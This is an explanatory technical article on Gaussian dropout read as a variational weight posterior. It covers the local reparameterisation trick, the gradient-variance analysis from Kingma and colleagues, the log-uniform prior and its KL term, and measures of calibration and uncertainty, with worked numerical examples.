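# Gaussian dropout as an approximate posterior in convolutional networks: local reparameterisation and the quality of its uncertainty estimates

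## What are a weight posterior and Gaussian dropout?

Gaussian dropout is a way of training neural networks that multiplies the signals passing from one layer to the next by random numbers centred on 1. Its first purpose was to limit overfitting, the tendency of a large network to fit accidents of its training data that do not recur in new data. Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015), in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, gave this noise a Bayesian interpretation, as uncertainty about the network's weights. On that interpretation, a network trained with Gaussian dropout should also yield an estimate of how far to trust each prediction. That estimate may still be poor, and its quality is an especially difficult question in convolutional networks, a common design for images, because they apply the same few weights at every place in the picture.

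### Layers, filters and minibatches

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x, forms weighted sums of them, and passes every sum through a fixed nonlinear function f. In the notation of Ting (2026), in *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy*, one layer computes

h = f(Wx + b),

where W is a matrix of weights and b a list of constants, the biases. The weighted sum Wx + b, before f acts on it, is the pre-activation. Suppose a unit has inputs 2 and 3, weights 0.5 and −1, and no bias. Its pre-activation is 1 − 3 = −2, and the popular function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero, turns that into 0. Without a nonlinear f the whole chain would collapse into a single linear map, however many layers it had.

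In a fully connected layer, every output has its own weight for every input. A convolutional layer instead slides a small filter, say 5 × 5 weights, across the image. At each position the layer computes one pre-activation, the weighted sum of the 25 pixels under the filter, and the grid of these sums is a feature map. For an image X and a filter K, the entry in row i and column j is the sum over m and n of K(m, n) · X(i+m−1, j+n−1). Using the same filter K for every i and j is called weight sharing.

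A 5 × 5 filter uses the same 25 weights at all 24 × 24 = 576 positions where it fits in a 28 × 28 image, while a fully connected layer with as many outputs would need 784 × 576 = 451,584 weights. Real layers have many filters, each spanning several input channels, but they reuse weights across positions in the same way. If one of the 25 weights is slightly off, it is off by the same amount at all 576 positions.

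Training looks for weights that make the observed labels probable. It usually does this by minimising the negative logarithm of that probability, which gradient descent lowers in small steps. Using all N training examples for each step would take too much computation, so the standard method uses a minibatch, a random subset of M examples (Ting gives 32 to 256 as common sizes), and multiplies the minibatch total by N/M to estimate the total for the full set.

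### From one set of weights to a distribution

Ordinary training ends with a single value for each weight, although many other settings might fit the data about as well. A Bayesian treatment keeps all the settings and attaches a probability to each. It starts from a prior p(w), a distribution over the weights w that expresses what one assumes before seeing any data. The likelihood p(D | w) is the probability of the training data D if the weights are w. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over weights once the data have been taken into account:

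p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D).

*Bayesian Neural Networks* (Charnock, Perreault-Levasseur and Lanusse, 2020) illustrates the idea with ten dice that land as nine ones and a six. Fair dice produce that result with a probability of 0.000017%. Dice loaded to show a one 90% of the time and a six otherwise produce it with a probability of about 38%. The likelihood therefore favours the loaded dice by a factor of more than two million, so prior odds of a thousand to one against loading become posterior odds of over two thousand to one in favour. In a neural network, the unknown weights correspond to the loading of the dice.

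To predict the label y of a new input x, one averages over the posterior:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw.

Where the plausible settings of the weights disagree about x, the averaged prediction spreads over several answers.

The posterior is hard to compute because of its denominator p(D), the probability of the data summed over every possible setting of the weights. In the dice example, with only two hypotheses, p(D) is a sum of two terms. Linear regression with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior has an exact formula for it. That formula doesn't apply to a network with nonlinear layers, and brute force is infeasible because trying just two values for each of a million weights would take 2^1,000,000 evaluations. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods can draw samples from the posterior without p(D), but the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and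 Trappenberg, 2026) describes them as computationally demanding and sensitive to their settings.

Variational inference turns the integral into an optimisation problem. One picks a family of simple distributions and searches it for the member closest to the posterior. That member, written q(w), is the variational posterior. The measure of closeness is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler): KL(q ‖ p) is the average of log q(w) − log p(w) over weights drawn from q. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. Computing it against the true posterior would again require p(D), so in practice one maximises a different quantity, the evidence lower bound or ELBO:

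ELBO(q) = E[log p(D | w)] − KL(q(w) ‖ p(w)),

where E stands for the average over weights drawn from q. The first term, the expected log-likelihood, is high when weights drawn from q give the training labels high probability. The second is a penalty that grows as q moves away from the prior.

Neither term contains p(D), but as Kingma and colleagues explain, the ELBO and the divergence from q to the true posterior always add up to log p(D), which does not depend on q. Raising the ELBO by changing q therefore reduces the divergence by the same amount. Because a divergence is never negative, the ELBO can never exceed log p(D), the logarithm of the evidence, which is why it is called the evidence lower bound.

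In a network, even the expected log-likelihood has no closed form, so one estimates it by drawing random weights from q and evaluating a minibatch. Local reparameterisation makes this estimate less noisy by sampling pre-activations instead of weights.

### What the mean-field assumption costs

The usual choice for q is a mean-field Gaussian, in which each weight has its own mean μ and variance σ² and all weights are independent. This doubles the number of values to learn. Independence is attractive because allowing every pair of weights to be correlated would add about half a trillion more values for a network with a million weights.

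The weights are rarely independent in the true posterior, because one weight can make up for an error in another. Take a model with two weights, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ plus noise, and training inputs that always have x₁ = x₂. The data constrain the sum of the weights but not their difference. With ten observations at (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and a variance of 1 for both the noise and the prior on each weight, the exact posterior gives the prediction at (1, 1) a variance of 2/21, about 0.10. The best mean-field Gaussian gives 2/11, about 0.18, which is too high. At (1, −1), a kind of input absent from the data, the exact variance is 2, the same as before training, but the mean-field variance is again 0.18, which is far too low.

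Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, proved a general version of this for Bayesian linear regression with the same prior variance on every weight. The mean-field predictive variance is at least as large as the exact one when averaged over the training inputs, and at most as large when averaged over all directions of the input space. The theorem does not extend to deep networks, but it suggests that the common description of mean-field inference as overconfident is too simple, because whether the variance is too high or too low depends on the input.

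### Binary dropout and its Gaussian version

Dropout was introduced to reduce overfitting. *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) describes the original, binary form, which randomly switches off units and their connections each time the network processes a training example. This prevents the network from relying on features that work only when one particular other unit is present. A network with n units has 2ⁿ such thinned versions, all sharing weights. At test time, the full network runs without noise, with its weights scaled down so that the expected input to each unit is the same as in training.

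An equivalent scheme does the scaling during training. Let p be the dropout rate, the probability of switching a unit off. (Srivastava and colleagues use p for the probability of keeping it, so their formulas look upside down beside most later ones.) The scheme multiplies each unit's output by a random number ξ, which is 0 with probability p and 1/(1−p) with probability 1−p. The mean of ξ is (1−p) · 1/(1−p) = 1. Its variance is the mean of ξ² minus 1:

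(1−p) · 1/(1−p)² − 1 = p/(1−p).

Nothing requires ξ to have only two values. Srivastava and colleagues also drew it from a Gaussian N(1, α), with mean 1 and noise variance α, and setting

α = p/(1−p)

gives the Gaussian noise the same mean and variance as the binary noise. A dropout rate of p = 0.5 corresponds to α = 0.5/0.5 = 1. A rate of p = 0.2 corresponds to α = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, a standard deviation of 0.5.

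Gaussian and binary dropout noise match only in their mean and variance. At p = 0.5, binary noise either sets a signal to zero or doubles it. Gaussian noise with α = 1 almost never sets a signal to exactly zero, but it is negative in about 16% of draws and then flips the signal's sign, which binary noise cannot do. At α = 0.25, the noise is negative in about 2% of draws.

These differences seem to matter little for accuracy. Srivastava and colleagues compared the two kinds of noise over ten random seeds. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a fully connected network had an error of 1.08% with binary noise and 0.95% with Gaussian noise. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, a network with three convolutional and two fully connected layers had an error of 12.6% with binary noise and 12.5% with Gaussian noise. The gap on CIFAR-10 is no larger than the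 margin of ±0.1 on each figure, so it is best treated as a tie. Error rates also don't show whether the noise carries any usable information about uncertainty.

Wang and Manning (2013) had arrived at Gaussian noise differently in *Fast dropout training*. They wanted to speed up binary dropout, which makes training much slower by repeatedly sampling a random subset of inputs. Under binary dropout, a pre-activation is a sum of many independent random terms, so it is approximately Gaussian by the central limit theorem. They therefore sampled from that Gaussian, or integrated over it, without drawing the individual zeros. They put the noise on the weighted sum, whereas Srivastava and colleagues put it on the signals that enter the sum. Both versions are called Gaussian dropout, and Kingma and colleagues connected both to a posterior over weights. Kingma and colleagues also proposed learning α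 from the data, which they called variational dropout; in plain Gaussian dropout, the experimenter sets α by hand.

### What an uncertainty estimate is for

A classifier assigns a probability to each class, and the largest of these is its confidence. Gillis and Trappenberg argue that accurate confidence matters in practice because a person may never question a wrong answer given with 95% confidence, but can step in before a decision is made if the reported uncertainty is high.

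Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data themselves, as when a smudged digit could be a 1 or a 7. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right weights, and the spread of the posterior represents it. Similarly, uncertainty about whether a die is loaded is epistemic, while uncertainty about how a loaded die will land next is aleatoric.

Many definitions also describe epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data will shrink. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a counterexample. Every training input is 0, and each label is a coin flip. At input 1, the label equals a hidden bit. The uncertainty about that label is wholly epistemic by the field's standard measure, yet no amount of data at input 0 reduces it, while a single label at input 1 removes it. The equivalent for an image classifier is a kind of picture missing from its training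 set. Gillis and Trappenberg add that the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is a modelling convention, and that the same variability can count as either, depending on the class of models considered.

Any estimate of uncertainty from dropout needs checking against outcomes. Ting points out that the spread of a noisy network's predictions tends to widen with the dropout rate, which is chosen for training. One check is calibration, the agreement between a network's confidence and how often its predictions are right. Calibration error is the gap between the two. If 80 of 100 predictions made with 90% confidence are correct, the gap is 10 percentage points. The usual summary, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it. A classifier can have a low error and still be useless. If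 ten classes are equally common, for example, a classifier that always gives each class a probability of 10% has no calibration error, but its predictions don't help tell the classes apart.

Negative log-likelihood on test data detects that case. It is the average of −log of the probability the network gave the correct label, so lower is better. An example scores 0.11 if that probability is 0.9 and 4.6 if it is 0.01, while the useless classifier scores 2.3 on every example. The measure depends on both accuracy and the quality of the confidence, so a poor score alone is not enough to tell which is at fault.

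Out-of-distribution detection uses an uncertainty score to distinguish familiar inputs from those unlike the training data, such as photographs of clothing shown to a network trained on digits. A common measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs, so a network can have a high AUROC even if its predicted probabilities are badly calibrated.

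## How can noise on weights be replaced by noise on pre-activations?

Gaussian noise on a network's weights is older than dropout. Hinton and van Camp's 1993 paper, *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, added it and adapted its level during learning to limit the amount of information in the weights. Variational inference now usually estimates the expected log-likelihood by sampling noise at every training step, and the direct way is to apply that noise to the weights.

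The usual form today writes each weight as

w = μ + σε,

where ε is a fresh draw from N(0, 1). All the randomness is then in ε, which does not depend on the values being learned. For a given ε, the weight is an ordinary differentiable function of μ and σ, so gradient descent can adjust both. This is the reparameterisation trick. Local reparameterisation, which Kingma and colleagues introduced, skips the weights and draws the pre-activations.

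The names "reparameterisation trick" and "local reparameterisation trick" are easy to mix up. *Variational Graph Neural Networks for Uncertainty Quantification in Inverse Problems* (2026), for example, uses "Local Reparameterization Trick" for w = μ + σε. An implementation that draws one random number per weight is using weight sampling, while one that draws one per pre-activation is using local reparameterisation.

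### From weight noise to pre-activation noise

Take one unit in a fully connected layer, with inputs a₁, a₂, … and weights w₁, w₂, …, each weight drawn independently from its own Gaussian N(μᵢ, σᵢ²). Leaving out the bias, the unit's pre-activation is

b = Σ aᵢwᵢ.

Multiplying a Gaussian variable by a fixed number a multiplies its mean by a and its variance by a². Adding independent Gaussian variables adds their means and their variances, and the sum is again Gaussian. So b is Gaussian, with

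mean γ = Σ aᵢμᵢ and variance δ = Σ aᵢ²σᵢ².

One can draw a single number ζ from N(0, 1) and set b = γ + √δ · ζ, without drawing the weights.

In Gaussian dropout, the spread of each weight is proportional to its size. If θᵢ is the mean weight, then σᵢ² = αθᵢ², and the variance of the pre-activation becomes δ = α Σ aᵢ²θᵢ². Suppose the inputs are 1 and 2, the mean weights are 0.5 and −0.25, and α = 0.25. The mean is

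1 · 0.5 + 2 · (−0.25) = 0,

and the variance is

0.25 · (1² · 0.5² + 2² · 0.25²) = 0.25 · (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.125,

which is a standard deviation of about 0.35. Drawing the two weights gives the same answer by a longer route. The first weight has a variance of 0.0625 and the second a variance of about 0.0156, which its input of 2 multiplies by 4, so each contributes 0.0625 to the total.

This saves only one random number for a unit with two inputs, but the saving grows with the size of the layer. Kingma and colleagues consider a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, which has a million weights. Sampling separate weights for each of M training examples takes M million random numbers, while sampling the pre-activations directly takes M thousand.

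Local reparameterisation also makes the arithmetic easier. A layer normally processes a whole minibatch in one large matrix product, which graphics processors compute very fast. Using different weights for every example splits that product into M small ones. Local reparameterisation keeps the large products but needs two of them, one of the inputs with the mean weights and one of the squared inputs with the weight variances. In a convolutional layer, these become two convolutions. The two products do not depend on each other, so they can run in parallel, as Wen, Vicol and colleagues (2018) point out in *Flipout*.

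### Which parts are exact

The Gaussian for b is exact even for a unit with only two inputs, as long as the inputs are fixed. Given those inputs, the pre-activations of different units in the layer are independent, because each unit has its own weights and the weights are independent (convolutional layers break this condition by sharing weights between units). Sampling a separate ζ for every unit therefore reproduces the joint distribution of the layer's pre-activations for a given example.

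When the noise is on the inputs instead, as in the dropout of Srivastava and colleagues, every unit in the layer receives the same noisy version of an input. If we add a second unit with mean weights 0.5 and 0 to the example, input noise gives the two pre-activations a correlation of 0.71, because both contain the noise on the first input. Noise on independent weights gives a correlation of zero. Each pre-activation on its own has the same Gaussian distribution in both cases. Sampling the pre-activations separately, as Wang and Manning did, ignores the dependence between them, though Kingma and colleagues note that it worked well anyway.

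The network's output is not Gaussian. In the example, b has mean 0 and variance 0.125. After a ReLU, the unit's output h is exactly 0 in half of all draws and positive in the other half, with an average of about 0.14, compared with 0 without noise. If h is the only input to two units in the next layer, their pre-activations are Gaussian and independent for any given h. Over all draws of h, however, each pre-activation is exactly 0 half the time, which is impossible for a Gaussian with positive variance. The two are also always 0 together, so they are not independent.

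Local reparameterisation handles this by working through the network one layer at a time. It draws the pre-activations of the first layer, applies the nonlinear function, treats the results as fixed inputs to the next layer, and so on. The weights of different layers are independent under q, so the final output for any one example has exactly the same distribution as under weight sampling.

The two methods differ when several examples are processed at once. If two images pass through the same randomly drawn weights, their pre-activations are correlated. Local reparameterisation gives each image its own noise, as if the weights had been drawn separately for each. The estimates of the training objective and its gradient are still right on average, because the expected log-likelihood is a sum with one term per example, and the average of a sum does not depend on whether its terms are correlated.

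With binary noise, the pre-activation is only approximately Gaussian, by the central limit theorem, and Wang and Manning relied on this approximation. At the matching dropout rate of 0.2, binary noise multiplies each input by either 0 or 1.25. In the example, the pre-activation is then 0 with probability 0.68, and 0.625 or −0.625 with probability 0.16 each. Its mean of 0 and variance of 0.125 are correct, but it takes only three values. The approximation is good with hundreds of inputs of similar weight. If one input dominates the sum, the pre-activation stays close to a two-valued distribution however many small inputs there are. Wang and Manning reported that their Gaussian approximation sped up training by an order of magnitude. Duvenaud (2013), in a summary in *ICML Highlight*, adds that this holds only under certain conditions.

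### Why a shared weight sample makes gradients noisy

Kingma and colleagues warn that even when a gradient estimate is right on average, gradient descent won't make much progress in any reasonable time if the estimate's variance is too large. Drawing separate weights for each example takes so much computation that the standard practice is to draw one set for the whole minibatch. This adds noise that larger minibatches cannot remove.

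Let Lᵢ be the log-likelihood of example i under the weights drawn for it. The minibatch estimate of the expected log-likelihood is N/M times the sum of the M values Lᵢ. The variance of that sum consists of M variances and M(M−1) covariances, one for each ordered pair of different examples. Multiplying by N²/M² gives

variance = N² · [ Var(Lᵢ)/M + ((M−1)/M) · Cov(Lᵢ, Lⱼ) ].

The variance term shrinks in proportion to 1/M. The covariance term does not shrink, because (M−1)/M approaches 1 as M grows.

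The covariance comes from the shared weights. A poor weight draw lowers the likelihood of many images at once, so their errors add up instead of cancelling. Kingma and colleagues show that the average covariance cannot be negative. This is because, when the examples are drawn independently from one distribution, it equals the variance across weight draws of the mean log-likelihood over all examples.

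Even a small covariance matters in a large batch. Suppose the variance of Lᵢ is 1 and the covariance is 0.01. The bracket is then 0.01 + 0.0099, or about 0.020, when M = 100, and about 0.010 when M = 10,000, so a hundred times as much computation only halves the variance. If every example had its own noise, the covariance from the weights would be zero, and the same increase in batch size would cut the variance from 0.01 to 0.0001. Local reparameterisation achieves this 1/M scaling without sampling a separate weight matrix for each example.

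The same algebra applies to each entry of the gradient, whose variance Wen and colleagues measured directly. They froze partly trained networks, gave the weights multiplicative Gaussian noise with a variance of 1, and estimated the gradient variance for batch sizes from 1 to about 8,000. With a shared weight sample, the variance fell as 1/M for small batches and then levelled off, always at a batch size between 100 and 1,000. With local reparameterisation, in a fully connected network trained on MNIST, the variance did not level off and was the lowest of the three methods they compared. The third method was flipout, a sampler that also works in layers with shared weights.

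### One noise variable per pre-activation

Local reparameterisation has lower variance than weight sampling, even when weight sampling uses a separate weight matrix for every example. The difference comes from the number of random variables that feed each pre-activation, not from covariance between examples, which neither method has.

For a single example, let g be the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the pre-activation b. Training also needs the derivative with respect to each weight variance σᵢ², and the chain rule gives it as g times the derivative of b. When the noise is on the weights, b = Σ aᵢ(μᵢ + σᵢεᵢ), and the result is

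g · aᵢεᵢ / (2σᵢ).

With local reparameterisation, b = γ + √δ · ζ, and the result is

g · aᵢ²ζ / (2√δ).

Both expressions have the correct average. In a layer with 1,000 inputs, though, εᵢ is one of a thousand random numbers in b, so it has little influence on g. The weight-sampling gradient multiplies g by a number mostly unrelated to it, and the useful signal is the small correlation between the two. With local reparameterisation, ζ is the only source of noise in b, so the correlation is much easier to estimate.

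Holding b fixed makes the comparison exact. Once b is known, so is ζ, but many combinations of ε₁, ε₂, … lead to the same b. The average of εᵢ over all those combinations is aᵢσᵢζ/√δ. Putting this average in place of εᵢ in the weight-sampling gradient gives

g · aᵢ · (aᵢσᵢζ/√δ) / (2σᵢ) = g · aᵢ²ζ / (2√δ),

which is the local gradient. In other words, local reparameterisation averages out all the weight noise that makes no difference to the pre-activation.

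Rao–Blackwellisation replaces a random quantity by its average given some other quantity, which leaves its mean unchanged and never raises its variance. Kingma and colleagues had already split the variance into two parts and shown that one vanishes under local reparameterisation. In *Rao-Blackwellised Reparameterisation Gradients*, Lam, Bui and colleagues (2025) identified local reparameterisation as a case of Rao–Blackwellisation and proved that, for fully connected layers with independent Gaussian weights, its gradient variance is never higher than that of weight sampling.

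Suppose the log-likelihood for the unit with inputs 1 and 2 is −b²/2 plus a constant, as in a regression with a target of 0, so that g = −b. The true derivative of the expected log-likelihood with respect to the variance of the first weight is −0.5. Weight sampling estimates it as −0.5(ε₁² + ε₁ε₂), which has a variance of 0.75. Local reparameterisation estimates it as −0.5ζ², which has a variance of 0.5. For n inputs that contribute equally to the noise, the variance under weight sampling is (n+1)/2 times the variance under local reparameterisation, or about 500 times with 1,000 inputs.

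Real networks gain much less because not every parameter benefits this much. If a layer learns μ and σ separately, the gradient for a mean is g · aᵢ under both methods, so local reparameterisation doesn't reduce its variance. In the dropout version of Kingma and colleagues, θᵢ sets both the mean and the spread of a weight, and its gradient under weight sampling is g · aᵢ(1 + √α · εᵢ). With many inputs, εᵢ is almost unrelated to g, so the factor in brackets multiplies the average squared gradient by about 1 + α. Local reparameterisation removes nearly all of that excess. Kingma and colleagues kept α at or below 1 during training, so the gain for these parameters should be at most about a factor of 2.

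Do, Tran and Venkatesh (2021) note in *Semi-Supervised Learning with Variational Bayesian Inference and Maximum Uncertainty Regularization* that a 2017 version of variational dropout by Molchanov, Ashukha and Vetrov instead learns θ and σ, and computes α as σ²/θ². This leaves the distribution of the pre-activation unchanged but removes the extra noise factor from the gradient for θ.

### Measurements on handwritten digits

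Kingma and colleagues measured both effects in a fully connected network with three hidden layers of ReLU units, trained on MNIST using variational dropout with independent weight noise. They took measurements after 10 epochs (passes through the training data), when the test error was 3%, and after 100 epochs, when it was 1.3%. Each time, they compared gradient estimates from batches of 1,000 examples with the gradient on the full training set. The table gives the average variance of those estimates.

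| Source of noise | Top layer, 10 epochs | Top layer, 100 epochs | Bottom layer, 10 epochs | Bottom layer, 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local reparameterisation | 7,800 | 1,200 | 190 | 110 |
| Separate weight sample for each example | 14,000 | 2,600 | 430 | 250 |
| One weight sample for each minibatch | 49,000 | 4,300 | 850 | 330 |
| No dropout noise | 2,800 | 59 | 130 | 9 |

Drawing one weight sample per example instead of one per minibatch removes the covariance. This reduced the variance more early in training than later. In the top layer, the variance was lower by a factor of 3.5 after 10 epochs and 1.7 after 100. In the bottom layer, the factors were 2.0 and 1.3.

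By the formula for the minibatch variance, a factor of 3.5 with 1,000 examples corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.0025 between the gradients of two examples. The covariance term then exceeds the variance term at batch sizes above about 400, which is within the range where Wen and colleagues saw the variance level off. For the bottom layer after 100 epochs, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 3,000, so a shared weight sample would do little harm there in batches of ordinary size.

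Moving from separate weight samples to local reparameterisation lowered the variance by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3 in all four columns, a gain that comes only from having fewer noise variables. The factor was close to the rough estimate of 2 for α near 1, and it didn't shrink as training went on. Together, the two gains made the variance 3 to 6 times lower than with the standard single weight sample.

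The last row of the table shows that dropout noise still adds a lot of variance, however one samples it. After 100 epochs, the gradient variance in the top layer was about 20 times higher with local reparameterisation than with no dropout noise.

Kingma and colleagues repeated the comparison for correlated weight noise, in which all the weights attached to one input share a single noise variable, which is equivalent to putting Gaussian noise on the inputs. The variances were generally much higher. Compared with drawing one sample per minibatch, local reparameterisation reduced the variance in the top layer from 310,000 to 29,000 after 10 epochs and from 20,000 to 5,800 after 100. In the bottom layer, it reduced the variance from 5,000 to 880 after 10 epochs and from 1,100 to 530 after 100. All of this gain comes from giving each example its own noise, because with correlated weight noise,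 local reparameterisation is the same procedure as drawing a separate weight sample for each example. This procedure is ordinary dropout training, except that α is learned.

In the paper's speed comparison, one epoch took 7.4 seconds with local reparameterisation and 1,635 seconds with a separate weight sample for each example, a ratio of about 220. However, hardly anyone would train a network the slower way. Compared with the standard method of drawing one weight sample per minibatch, local reparameterisation needs an extra matrix product per layer but has lower variance.

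That lower variance can shorten training when batches are large. Wen and colleagues trained a fully connected Bayesian network in batches of 8,192 and found that flipout needed about a third as many iterations as sharing one weight sample across the batch. Local reparameterisation performed about as well as flipout.

Local reparameterisation speeds up training but does not make the trained network more accurate. Lam and colleagues trained a two-layer network on MNIST in batches of 80. Local reparameterisation ran at 48 steps per second, against 10.5 for weight sampling, and had a much lower gradient variance. After 20 epochs, the test accuracies were 97.99% and 98.00%. Lam and colleagues expected similar accuracies because the two gradients have the same average and so lead to the same model after enough steps. Local reparameterisation fits the same mean-field posterior faster, so any faults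 caused by the mean-field assumption or the choice of prior remain.

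## In what sense is Gaussian dropout a variational posterior?

Variational inference needs a distribution q over the weights and a prior p. Gaussian dropout, as Srivastava and colleagues proposed it, has neither and simply multiplies the network's signals by noise during training. Kingma and colleagues obtained q by moving the noise from the signals onto the weights, then found a prior under which ordinary dropout training already maximises the ELBO.

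### A spread proportional to the weight

Multiplying a learned value θ by noise ξ drawn from N(1, α) gives a random weight w = θξ. Its mean is θ and its variance is αθ², so

q(w) = N(θ, αθ²).

The standard deviation, √α · |θ|, is a fixed fraction of the weight's size. With α = 0.25, a weight of 2 has a standard deviation of 1, and a weight of 0.02 has a standard deviation of 0.01.

Unlike a general mean-field Gaussian, Gaussian dropout with one shared α cannot combine a large mean with a small variance, or the reverse, because it assumes that the data determine every weight to within the same percentage. This assumption is hard to defend for weights that the data leave undetermined. Suppose one pixel is 0 (black) in every training image. The weights attached to it never affect a prediction during training, so they stay at their random starting values, and their posterior should be as wide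 as the prior. Under q, a weight that started at 0.01 has a standard deviation of only 0.005. If a new image is bright at that pixel, the spread of the network's predictions will barely reflect that the weight is arbitrary.

### Independent and correlated weight noise

A fully connected layer has a mean weight θᵢⱼ from each input i to each unit j. With independent weight noise, each weight has its own noise variable, so wᵢⱼ = θᵢⱼξᵢⱼ. This corresponds to the Gaussian dropout of Wang and Manning. With correlated weight noise, all the weights leaving input i share one noise variable, so wᵢⱼ = θᵢⱼξᵢ. This is the same as multiplying the input by ξᵢ, as Srivastava and colleagues did.

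For given inputs aᵢ, a single pre-activation bⱼ has the same distribution in both versions, with variance α Σ aᵢ²θᵢⱼ². The versions differ in how two units j and k of the same layer vary together:

- independent weight noise: Cov(bⱼ, bₖ) = 0
- correlated weight noise: Cov(bⱼ, bₖ) = α Σ aᵢ²θᵢⱼθᵢₖ

The second formula follows because the random parts of bⱼ and bₖ, Σ aᵢθᵢⱼ(ξᵢ − 1) and Σ aᵢθᵢₖ(ξᵢ − 1), contain the same factors (ξᵢ − 1). In their product, each squared factor averages α, and the terms that mix different inputs average zero. For inputs of 1 and 2, α = 0.25, and mean weights of (0.5, −0.25) for one unit and (0.5, 0) for the other, the covariance is 0.25 · (1 · 0.25 + 4 · 0) = 0.0625, which gives the correlation of 0.71 found earlier for input noise. The covariance is negative when two units mainly weight the same inputs with opposite signs.

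*Structured Dropout Variational Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) describes correlated weight noise as W = diag(ξ)Θ, where Θ holds the mean weights with one row per input. The weights in a row are correlated because they are all multiplied by the same noise value, while the weights in a column, which all feed one unit, are independent.

This greatly restricts the correlated version as a posterior. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units has only 1,000 random numbers for its million weights. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2017), in *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian*, point out that all the posterior's probability lies along the directions set by θ, so the noise can lengthen, shorten or flip a row of weights but cannot change the proportions within it. Kingma and colleagues treat only the scale factors ξᵢ as having a posterior and fit θ by maximum likelihood. Only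 independent weight noise gives a mean-field posterior over the weights themselves.

*Dropout as a Structured Shrinkage Prior* (2018) treats the noise as part of the prior instead of the posterior. If a weight has a Gaussian prior and is multiplied by random noise, the product has a prior that is a mixture of Gaussians with different variances. Dropout is then an assumption about the weights rather than a way of inferring them, so one can approximate the posterior by any method, including Markov chain Monte Carlo.

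### Why the prior is log-uniform

With a fixed α, dropout training adjusts θ to maximise the expected log-likelihood and nothing else. The ELBO also contains the KL term. Maximising the ELBO over θ is therefore the same as dropout training only if the KL term does not depend on θ. Kingma and colleagues showed that the log-uniform prior

p(w) = C/|w|

has this property. It is flat over log|w|, so it gives a weight the same chance of having a size between 0.01 and 0.1 as between 0.1 and 1.

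The KL divergence is the average of log q(w) − log p(w) under q. Let r be the density of the noise ξ. Stretching a distribution by a factor of |θ| divides its density by |θ|, so

E[log q(w)] = E[log r(ξ)] − log|θ|.

For the prior, −log p(w) = log|w| − log C, and log|w| = log|θ| + log|ξ|, so

−E[log p(w)] = log|θ| + E[log|ξ|] − log C.

Adding the two lines cancels log|θ|. For Gaussian noise, E[log r(ξ)] is −0.5 log α plus a constant, which leaves

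KL(q ‖ p) = E[log|ξ|] − 0.5 log α + constant.

Changing θ shifts the distribution of log|w| without changing its shape, so a prior that is flat in log|w| gives the same KL penalty for every θ.

Kingma and colleagues argue that only the log-uniform prior makes the KL divergence independent of θ, because any further term in log p(w) would have an average that depends on θ. This argument applies to priors fixed in advance. *Variational Bayesian Dropout with a Hierarchical Prior* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2018) gives each weight a zero-mean Gaussian prior and fits its variance during training. With the best prior variance, (1 + α)θ², the KL divergence becomes 0.5 log(1 + 1/α), which also doesn't depend on θ. *Neural Variational Dropout Processes* (2025) achieves the same independence with a learned prior of the dropout form. The log-uniform prior remains the standard choice in variational dropout,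 although its total probability is infinite, which Hron and colleagues believe invalidates the Bayesian interpretation.

The correlated version doesn't need the log-uniform prior to keep the KL term independent of θ. Any prior works if it is placed only on the scale factors ξᵢ.

### What the KL term charges for

Kingma and colleagues interpret the KL term as a limit on the number of significant digits stored for each weight. With α = 0.01, the noise is 10% of the weight's size, so roughly one digit is meaningful. With α = 0.0001, the noise is 1%, so about two are. Reducing α by a factor of 100 raises −0.5 log α by 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, so each extra digit adds a penalty equivalent to about 2.3 units of log-likelihood per weight.

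The average E[log|ξ|] has no elementary formula. Kingma and colleagues computed it numerically and fitted a cubic:

−KL ≈ constant + 0.5 log α + c₁α + c₂α² + c₃α³,

with c₁ = 1.16145124, c₂ = −1.50204118 and c₃ = 0.58629921. The fit is for α ≤ 1. Beyond that range the cubic soon fails: at α = 10 the terms after the constant add up to about 449, when the correct value is about 0.59.

Hron and colleagues later expressed the divergence exactly as an infinite series and derived a formula for its gradient using the Dawson integral, a standard special function. They also proved that the divergence always falls as α rises. It approaches a limit, which one can set to zero because the additive constant is arbitrary. With that choice, the exact divergence per weight is about 2.9 at α = 0.01, 1.2 at α = 0.25, 0.43 at α = 1 and 0.02 at α = 20.

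### Learning the noise variance

Variational dropout treats α as part of q and learns it by maximising the ELBO. Maximising the expected log-likelihood alone would tend to switch the noise off, because this term is usually higher with less noise. The KL term counteracts this by penalising small values of α.

One can learn a separate α for each layer, unit or weight. A single α per layer adjusts only the layer's overall noise level. With a separate α for every weight, q can match any mean-field Gaussian with nonzero means, because any variance σ² equals αθ² for some α. This removes the assumption that all weights have the same percentage error.

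*Flowing with Confidence* (2026) uses a recent variant in which a small additional network predicts α from the input, which lets the noise level vary between easy and hard inputs. However, a posterior p(w | D) depends only on the training data, so a distribution over weights that changes with each input no longer approximates one fixed posterior.

With independent weight noise, the KL term can far outweigh the log-likelihood. In a layer with a million weights, raising a shared α from 0.25 to 1 lowers the KL term by about 730,000. By comparison, a network that gives all ten digits equal probability has a total log-likelihood of about −138,000 on the 60,000 MNIST training images, so even perfect predictions would raise it by only about 138,000. With correlated weight noise, the same layer has only 1,000 scale factors, and the same change in α lowers the KL term by about 730.

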